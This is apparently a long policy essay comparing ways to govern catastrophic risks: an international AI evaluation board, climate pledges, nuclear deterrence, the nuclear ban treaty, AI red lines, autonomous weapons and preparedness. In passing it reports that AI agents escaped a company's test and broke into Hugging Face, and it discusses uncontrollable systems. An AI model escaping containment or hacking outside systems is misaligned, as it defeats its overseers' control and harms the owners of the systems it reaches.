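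An AI board would have fewer such regulators to rely on. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model. But most frontier developers are based in the United States, where a June 2026 executive order only invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to Brookings, the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. An American official could agree to a standard at the board and have no way to enforce it at home.

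Canada also seems to want a more hands-on body than the FSB, which does not inspect banks. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they do what their developers intend (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The board would need testers, secure premises and access to unreleased models, which companies would have to agree to give unless national laws required it.

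The idea has some support. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wants to work with Canada and Britain on evaluation, verification and early warning (CityNews (2026), *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*). On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries urged UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and help with verification. On the same day, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija (2026), *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The board did not yet exist on 3 December 2026. Solomon called for one "very quickly" that day but would not say whether other governments had agreed to it (Global News (2026)).

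### Weak pledges, vetoes and late evidence

A government that writes its own pledge can choose one it would have met anyway. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that even if every country kept its climate pledge, the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century. Supporters answer that pledges are designed to start weak and become stronger over successive rounds, and that estimates made before the Paris Agreement were considerably higher. It is unclear whether the agreement caused that improvement, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper.

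Consensus lets the least willing countries veto joint decisions. At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, governments negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline without agreeing on an overall political text. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but promoted capturing carbon from smokestacks, which critics feared would excuse further drilling. The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those who objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Russia (Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026)).

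The EU defended its refusal by saying that consensus does not justify a weak text (Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It had a point, because a declaration that dropped the Dubai language on fossil fuels would have helped any government that wanted to forget it, whereas the failed talks left that language in place. Countries also adopted 46 narrower decisions in Antalya, on subjects such as carbon markets and plans for adapting to a warmer climate (Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*), and they must still submit pledges and reports. The lack of money is a more serious problem. Donors pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which wants at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, and poor countries may lose interest in a process that requires plans they cannot pay for.

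The AI summits are not based on a treaty, so a new host can drop its predecessor's unfinished work. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) attribute this to informal rules and agendas set by each host. They recommend a lasting secretariat and two tracks, so that a large public event does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. Bengio, a co-author, has also defended the summits as they are, arguing that countries can coordinate informally long before they are ready for a treaty (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

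The Seoul commitments are the best evidence for that defence. CSIS found that many of the companies had published their frameworks by the Paris summit, even though the summit ignored them. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice now commit to much the same kind of framework, under a law that carries fines. A voluntary promise can thus give regulators a tested practice to build on, if a government is willing to make it compulsory.

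The hardest problem for scientific panels on AI is reporting in time. An IPCC assessment takes more than five years, which is tolerable for a danger that builds over decades. Bengio's team published an interim update in October 2025 because, they wrote, the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The UN panel warned on 1 July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

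Governments could respond faster to a dangerous test result if they agreed in advance which results should trigger which response. The Seoul thresholds could have done this, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration included them. Canada and its partners returned to the idea in their September statement. They suggested that a new institution should call governments together when a model crosses such a threshold, but did not say where the thresholds should be.

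## The case for deterrence and agreements between the strongest powers

Pledges and scientific panels work only as long as the strongest governments choose to take part. Supporters of deterrence expect these governments to stop cooperating whenever they feel seriously threatened. No higher authority can force the United States, Russia or China to keep the peace. On this view, a government can protect its people only by making sure that any attacker would lose more than it gained, and by settling the most dangerous questions directly with its rivals.

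The threat of retaliation has little bearing on climate change, because no government emits CO2 as an attack on another. Agreements between great powers can still help. In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their climate targets together, which made it much easier to conclude the Paris Agreement a year later.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Suppose an attacker would gain G, expects the victim to retaliate with probability q, and would lose C if that happened. The attack does not pay if

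q × C > G

If a government values a neighbour's province at 10 and its own main cities at 1,000, any chance of nuclear retaliation above 1% outweighs the gain. If the victim could only do damage worth 20 with conventional weapons, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 50%. Supporters of deterrence conclude that nuclear weapons can keep the peace even when the threat to use them is doubtful. This calculation assumes that the attacker thinks calmly and knows what is going on.

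The victim must also be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. If one side could destroy all the other's weapons at once, q would fall to zero. In a crisis, the stronger side might then attack because it expected to win, and the weaker side might fire first for fear of losing its weapons. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. It is also why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in a 1972 treaty, since a shield against retaliation would have made a first strike more tempting.

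A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982, but Argentina still invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, because hardly anyone thought Britain would use nuclear weapons over a few remote islands. Threats on behalf of an ally, known as extended deterrence, raise the same doubt. If Russia attacked Estonia and the United States replied with nuclear weapons, Russia could destroy American cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether Americans would trade New York for Paris, and France went on building its own arsenal. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary of the 1960s, said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

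The economist Thomas Schelling suggested how a threat could be believable even if carrying it out would be suicidal. A government can put its forces on alert or send troops to the border, which creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls. Its rival may doubt that an American president would choose to sacrifice New York, but can easily believe that a crisis might escalate unintentionally. On Schelling's account, deterrence depends partly on some danger of unintended war.

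### Who protects Europe

| Force | Estimated size | Who can order its use | Link to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs in Europe | About 100, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey | US president | Allies plan for their use together |
| British | About 225 warheads, for submarines | British prime minister | Committed to NATO's defence |
| French | About 290 warheads, for submarines and aircraft | French president | Outside NATO's nuclear planning |

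Under NATO's sharing arrangements, American troops guard the bombs in peacetime and only the US president can release them. In a war, pilots from some host countries would drop them from their own aircraft. Many other governments argue that this violates the NPT, which forbids the nuclear powers from handing their weapons to anyone. NATO replies that the United States keeps full control of the bombs unless a war begins.

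France has never joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966, though its allies regard the French arsenal as an important addition to their own deterrent, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz. The French arsenal is small compared with those of the United States and Russia, which each have about 1,700 warheads deployed, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*.

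Doubts about American protection have pushed Britain and France towards a wider role. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 fighter jets able to carry American nuclear bombs. A month later Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both.

President Emmanuel Macron went further on 2 March 2026 with a policy of "forward deterrence". France will increase its arsenal for the first time since 1992 and stop publishing its size. Nuclear-armed French aircraft may deploy temporarily to allied countries, and allies may join French nuclear exercises. France began talks with Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark, according to AP's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026). By October it was working with ten countries on new infrastructure,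 early warning and intelligence sharing (The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*).

The French president alone would still decide whether to fire. Florian Galleri, a deterrence expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told AP that this contradicts the plan's purpose, because collective defence needs joint planning and a country could hardly launch a nuclear strike without consulting its partner. The partners also want different things. Poland welcomed the offer, while Denmark ruled out French nuclear weapons on its soil. Germany's conventional forces will take part in French exercises, but Germany and France said in a joint statement that European security still relied on American protection (AFP's *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer* (2026)).

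For now the French plan can only supplement that protection. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls it a valuable contribution whose success depends on NATO's existing arrangements. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that poor coordination with NATO could send mixed signals to an enemy. The offer may also be short-lived, because France elects a new president in 2027 and Macron cannot stand again.

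National governments make all of these decisions, and the EU has no say in them. The EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the TEU, obliges governments to help a member under attack but gives EU institutions no control over how they do so. The EU can play only a minor part. Macron wants his partners to supply early-warning systems, air defences and long-range conventional missiles, and EU defence loans can help governments buy some of this equipment.

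### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down, and the heat was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun and told his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Other veterans have disputed how close Savitsky came to firing.

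The second case began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported from satellite data that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations with Washington were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. But Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

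Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov alone prevented a war, because Soviet commanders would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. This makes the 1983 alarm less frightening than popular accounts suggest. The B-59 episode is more worrying, because the officers could have fired without a further check from Moscow.

### Skill or luck

Even a small yearly risk becomes large over a lifetime. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is

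1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Defenders of deterrence dispute the assumption that the risk stays constant. In 1962 fear of nuclear war led John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev to a bargain in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to withdraw its own from Turkey. They set up a hotline the following year, and the United States put electronic locks on more of its weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that leaders become cautious once any mistake could destroy their country. Great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before 1945 and have not fought another since.

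Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear accidents in *The Limits of Safety*, was less confident in such precautions because safety devices can create new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off an alarm against saboteurs. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

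Eighty years without a nuclear war would be quite likely under very different levels of risk:

| Chance of war each year | Chance of at least one war in 50 years | Chance of 80 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 44.8% |
| 3% | 78.2% | 8.7% |

The long peace is therefore good evidence against a risk of 3% a year. But it is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so someone who began by thinking these two figures equally plausible should now favour the lower by about two to one. The odds would reach ten to one only after roughly 250 years without war.

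A lower risk would not prove that deterrence caused it, either. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that the great powers would have had little wish for another world war after 1945 even without nuclear weapons. The record is also a weak guide to the future, since the rivalry now involves three large nuclear powers and new technologies. The case for deterrence has to rest on particular crises, where the evidence is mixed. Fear made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful, but neither could control what happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.

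Direct talks are meant to reduce that kind of danger. In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Washington, Beijing and AI

American AI policy follows the same preference for national power and direct deals. Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN on 22 September 2026, saying that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution and that the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the United States and China to begin a dialogue like the one between the Cold War rivals (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules,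 calls them 'globalist scheme'*).

At home, Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board should then check that the controls work.

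Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside audit is better than a company's own word. But deterrence theorists consider it essential that the penalty for breaking an agreement outweigh the gain, and the accord has no such penalty.

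The talks with China have gone further than the speech at the UN suggested. Trump and Xi agreed on a formal AI dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (SCMP (2026)). In Washington in September, they also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

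Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, and damaged the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might take it for the start of a war. A quick and believable message from Washington could stop them from retaliating, but only if the company had already told the American government.

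The two governments have not said which incidents they must report. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and no such shared understanding exists for AI. The article also objects that two countries might settle these definitions and then present them to everyone else. Even with agreed definitions, a government may be reluctant to report an accident because the report could reveal what its most advanced models can do.

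Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

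Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, expects the United States and China to manage AI accidents together but not to limit what their AI can do, because each fears that the other would pull ahead (The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*). The results so far support this. A channel for communicating about incidents could prevent a war over a runaway system, but it would not stop either country from building a system that nobody could bring back under control.

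### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Either prospect would give rival states reason to stop the project.

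Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project. If the project looked dangerous, the government could secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, which could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

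MAIM requires countries to act earlier than nuclear deterrence does. A country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, but waiting until a rival has a superintelligence may be too late. The country must therefore detect the project and act while the danger is still uncertain. This rewards striking early, which second-strike forces such as missile submarines were supposed to prevent.

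The sums are also less favourable. Successful sabotage takes away the prize, so the formula for inspections applies. If a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and would lose 5 if its data centre failed, it will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 100/105, or about 95%. If rivals raised the possible loss to 1,000 by threatening a wider war, a chance of about 9% would be enough to deter it. But they would have to convince the government that they would risk such a war over a computer project.

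*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), criticises MAIM on similar grounds, warning that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The falling need for compute would hamper saboteurs as well as inspectors.

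Hendrycks and colleagues foresee some of these dangers. They want the powers to make clear in advance which acts would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to open their data centres to inspection, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a project broke the rules. Without inspection, a government could not easily tell a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that runs chatbots, and might attack the wrong one. MAIM would therefore require governments that are preparing to sabotage each other to accept much of the verification that treaty supporters want.

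## The case for outright prohibition

Deterrence may prevent war for decades, but it has to work every time. Supporters of prohibition think some technologies are too dangerous for anyone, even careful governments, to manage indefinitely, and that countries should outlaw them without waiting for the owners to agree. They expect a ban to first turn a weapon from a source of prestige into an embarrassment, making it harder for its owner to win allies, investors and public money for it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) argues that outlawed weapons lose their political status and, with it, the resources for their production.

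### What the nuclear ban forbids

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 countries adopted in 2017 and which took effect in January 2021, forbids its parties to develop, test, make, own, transfer or use nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to threaten to use these weapons, which rules out nuclear deterrence. Parties may not host another country's nuclear weapons, as Germany and Italy do, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. The ban on helping would probably stop a party from taking part in exercises for nuclear strikes, even if it contributed only conventional aircraft.

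A nuclear-armed state could destroy its weapons before joining and then let inspectors confirm that it had ended the programme for good. South Africa did something similar under the NPT. It dismantled its six bombs, joined in 1991 and later showed the IAEA its records.

A state could also join the treaty first and disarm afterwards. If Britain did so, it would have to take its missiles out of service at once and submit a plan for destroying its warheads within 60 days. It would negotiate the plan with an international authority and need the other parties' approval. The parties have set a ten-year limit for destroying the warheads, which they can extend by up to five years, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*. A country that only hosts another's weapons would have 90 days to remove them, according to ICAN's *Vienna Declaration and Action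 Plan*.

According to the Monitor, even the United States or Russia could meet the ten-year limit. The United States had about 5,200 warheads in 2023, including retired ones, so it would have to dismantle about 520 a year. It dismantled only 184 in 2022, but more than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s.

Verifying disarmament would be harder. The treaty leaves the parties to choose the authority responsible, and they are still discussing how it should work. NATO and several nuclear powers dismiss the treaty as a call for "unilateral" and "unverifiable" disarmament. The Monitor replies that rivals could join together and disarm in step. This answers the objection about unilateral disarmament better than the one about verification. Each rival would still want proof that the other had hidden nothing, and inspectors would have to provide it without learning how to build a warhead.

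### The first Review Conference

Membership is still growing, though slowly. In September 2025 the number of countries that had signed or joined reached 99, a majority of the world's states, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By December 2026 it was 101, made up of 75 parties and 26 countries that had signed but not ratified.

The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, but 46 other countries attended as observers. According to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the parties agreed on a declaration calling for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines. They also urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command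 and early-warning systems.

The most practical result was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. The treaty requires parties to assist victims on their territory and clean up contaminated land, but the conference postponed creating a trust fund for this work. Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said the meeting had already influenced the nuclear powers, citing Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its tests and France's widened compensation law. Veterans and test victims in both countries had campaigned for years, so the conference may have affected the timing more than the decisions.

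### The humanitarian argument and its precedents

Supporters of the TPNW start from what nuclear weapons do to people, rather than from the military balance between states, as most arms control does. No country has enough hospital beds to treat the burns from one nuclear explosion over a large city, and radiation would stop rescuers from reaching many of the injured. Famine could then spread to neutral countries. The treaty's preamble concludes that any use of nuclear weapons would break the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The nuclear powers disagree. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake.

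Campaigners had used the same approach against landmines. Talks in 1996 that required consensus produced only weak limits, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban without the others, and they signed it in Ottawa the next year. Norway led a similar effort that in 2008 produced a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even so, parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production, citing a lack of orders and the political climate. This is good evidence that stigma can affect a country that never signed the ban.

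War has since weakened the bans on cluster munitions and landmines. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved landmines for it in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which fear a Russian attack, left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026. Generals had regarded mines as useful but replaceable, whereas the nuclear powers believe their survival may depend on nuclear weapons. If Russia's neighbours will not give up mines while Russia keeps them, Britain and France are unlikely to give up nuclear warheads while Russia keeps its own.

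### A divided European Union

Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members that have joined the TPNW. Of the other 24, all but Cyprus belong to NATO, and no NATO member has joined the treaty. Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 44 states that oppose the treaty, 33 of them European.

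The TPNW's parties and NATO's members have endorsed contradictory statements on nuclear deterrence. In 2025 the TPNW's parties declared that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). A year later, NATO's members rejected attempts to make deterrence seem illegitimate and denied that the treaty changed their legal obligations, as The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China* reports.

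Since EU foreign policy normally requires unanimity, the EU can neither support nor condemn the TPNW. It can still act where its members agree. EEAS's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lists joint EU statements for the general debate and all three main committees of the 2026 NPT conference, and conclusions ministers adopted beforehand. The members can jointly defend inspections and the ban on nuclear tests, but they do not agree on whether Europe should rely on nuclear weapons for its security.

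France's offer to extend its deterrent could make that silence harder to maintain. If the EU helped pay for early-warning systems that also served French nuclear forces, Austria or Ireland might object that the TPNW forbids them to assist those forces. A government could avoid the problem by paying for the systems itself, but this would limit how far the EU can build a common defence.

### Has the nuclear ban had any effect?

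No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, so it binds none of them. The number of warheads available for use rose by 141 in 2025, to 9,745 (Euronews, 2026). The world's total fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,512 in early 2023, but most of the cuts were made to the American and Russian arsenals in the 1990s and early 2000s, long before the ban. Public pressure also works unevenly, because Dutch voters can vote out a government for hosting American bombs, while Russians who protest against their own country's arsenal risk prison.

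Supporters answer that a ban should change the attitudes of allies, banks and the public before it changes arsenals. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, decided in January 2018 to sell its shares in nuclear weapons makers, citing changes in society, including internationally. Several other European banks and funds have similar policies. But Norway's oil fund began excluding such companies more than ten years before the TPNW, so the treaty cannot explain every decision. Selling shares also does a weapons maker little direct harm, because another investor buys them and the company's income comes from government contracts. Divestment shows that some investors consider the weapons unacceptable, but it has not visibly slowed their production.

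Division within the EU may limit even that effect. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that sustainable-investment benchmarks exclude only weapons banned by conventions that most member states have joined. The exclusion would cover landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, since only three member states have joined the TPNW.

Little in the record supports opponents' further concern that a second nuclear treaty will weaken the NPT. Flatoff and Kimball trace the failure of the 2015 NPT conference, two years before the TPNW existed, to a dispute over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2026 the dispute was over Iran. The final draft in 2026 kept a reference to the TPNW, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review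 Conference*.

A more specific criticism of the TPNW is that it was a missed chance to raise the standard for inspections. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept basic IAEA safeguards and to keep any stricter ones they already have, but it does not make them adopt the Additional Protocol. The NPT does not require the protocol either.

### Red lines for AI

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a ban would not require any state to give one up. Governments set a precedent for such early action in 1995, when they outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. But a ban on superintelligence would need a threshold that people can recognise before someone crosses it.

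| Banned thing | What would reveal a breach | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | A warhead, or parts and material for one | A state that could assemble one in weeks |
| Superintelligence | Tests, perhaps only after someone has built it | A model that surpasses experts in science but not in everything |
| Autonomous weapon | Software that chooses its own targets | A drone sent against one convoy but free to choose among its vehicles |
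| New fossil fuel project | A new well or mine | An old oilfield that its owner expands |

Scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, urging governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The *Global Call* lists dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation but does not say what AI developers should be forbidden to do. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it left governments with the hardest task, deciding what to prohibit. By early December 2026, they had not reached such an agreement.

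In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more radical demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence much as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The definition describes the goal clearly enough, but regulators would need a limit they could apply before training, such as one on computing power. A limit on computing power would have the same weakness that inspectors of AI would face.

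A ban could instead target a particular activity. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted at the Vatican in July, says that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That rule is clear, although outsiders could hardly check compliance. The declaration also opposes fully automated AI self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt the process. The wording of this second rule is easier to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve each experiment and deny that the work was fully automated.

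Stigma may also work too slowly. Supporters of the nuclear ban can wait decades for attitudes to change, provided that no war breaks out. With superintelligence, a single developer outside the ban could cause a catastrophe. A prohibition would therefore need inspections and penalties from the start, and the states with the most advanced developers would have to accept them.

### Autonomous weapons

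Governments have made more progress on defining lethal autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots". They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful weapons whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

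In September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the revised definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. On his reading, a weapon falls within the definition if soldiers instruct it to find and attack any tank in an area, but not if they choose a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it.

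Meeting the definition does not by itself make a weapon illegal. The draft elements would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and would subject the rest to human judgement and control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the text but wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine might shoot a soldier who was trying to surrender. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

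The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but its members disagreed about what they had accepted. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing reason for any new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Turkey insisted that even the word "must" only restated duties that states already had.

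The same dispute continued at the convention's Review Conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four non-European countries proposed negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years to discuss voluntary guidelines. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

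Supporters of a treaty could now follow the landmine precedent and negotiate outside the consensus forum. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Supporters could write a stronger ban without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind two of the armies most likely to use the weapons. Small armed groups can also buy or build simple autonomous drones, so even a treaty that every state joined would need strong domestic enforcement.

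### A treaty against fossil fuels

Campaigners have borrowed the language of nuclear arms control for climate change. Their proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop new coal, oil and gas projects, phase out existing production and help workers and poorer countries adapt. By the end of 2025, 18 countries had joined the effort to negotiate it. Most are small island states, but they also include Colombia, a large coal exporter. The European Parliament endorsed the idea in 2022, though it cannot commit the member states to such a treaty.

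Inspectors could easily identify coal mines, but the world still gets about four-fifths of its energy from fossil fuels, so the treaty would have to phase them out gradually. Producers outside it could also profit from its members' restraint. If, for example, members cut coal output by 100 million tonnes and the resulting price rise led other countries to mine 60 million tonnes more, world consumption would fall by only 40 million tonnes, while the members would bear the full loss of income. The cut would still help the climate, but Colombia would have good reason to ask for compensation before closing its mines.

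## The case for preparedness: how risk managers work across hazards

Treaties, market rules, pledges, deterrence and bans all aim mainly to prevent catastrophe. Professional risk managers expect some of these efforts to fail, so they want governments to look for every kind of disaster that could overwhelm them, rank the dangers, and prepare to keep people alive whatever the cause. Hadja Lahbib, the EU's commissioner for crisis management, said in March 2026 that Europe could "turn away and hope for the best" or prepare (Anews' *EU warns of borderless crises as global threats grow more interconnected* (2026)).

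Very different disasters can do the same damage. A nuclear explosion, a solar storm or escaped AI agents could each cut off a region's electricity, leaving its hospitals dependent on generators. A government can buy generators without knowing which disaster will come, and without the consent from rivals that a treaty would require.

### The risk manager's cycle

Risk managers begin by listing hazards (anything that could cause serious harm). They estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, relying on expert judgement where there are no past cases to count. Then they map exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). According to Lentini's *An analysis of current and emerging risks*, about 87 million Europeans, a fifth of the population, live with more than one natural hazard, such as floods, landslides or wildfires. The same flood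 will kill more people where many residents are old and have no car.

The next step is to choose measures. Suppose a town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would cost €500 million. Its expected loss is 2% of €500 million, or €10 million a year. A barrier that halved the damage would save €5 million a year on average, so it is worth building if it costs less than that a year.

Someone, usually a ministry, must then be responsible for the risk. Otherwise each department may assume that another is dealing with it. Whoever is responsible tests the plan in an exercise, corrects it and starts the cycle again. Governments often fail to make the corrections. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Officials had not acted on most of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

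### Three layers of defence

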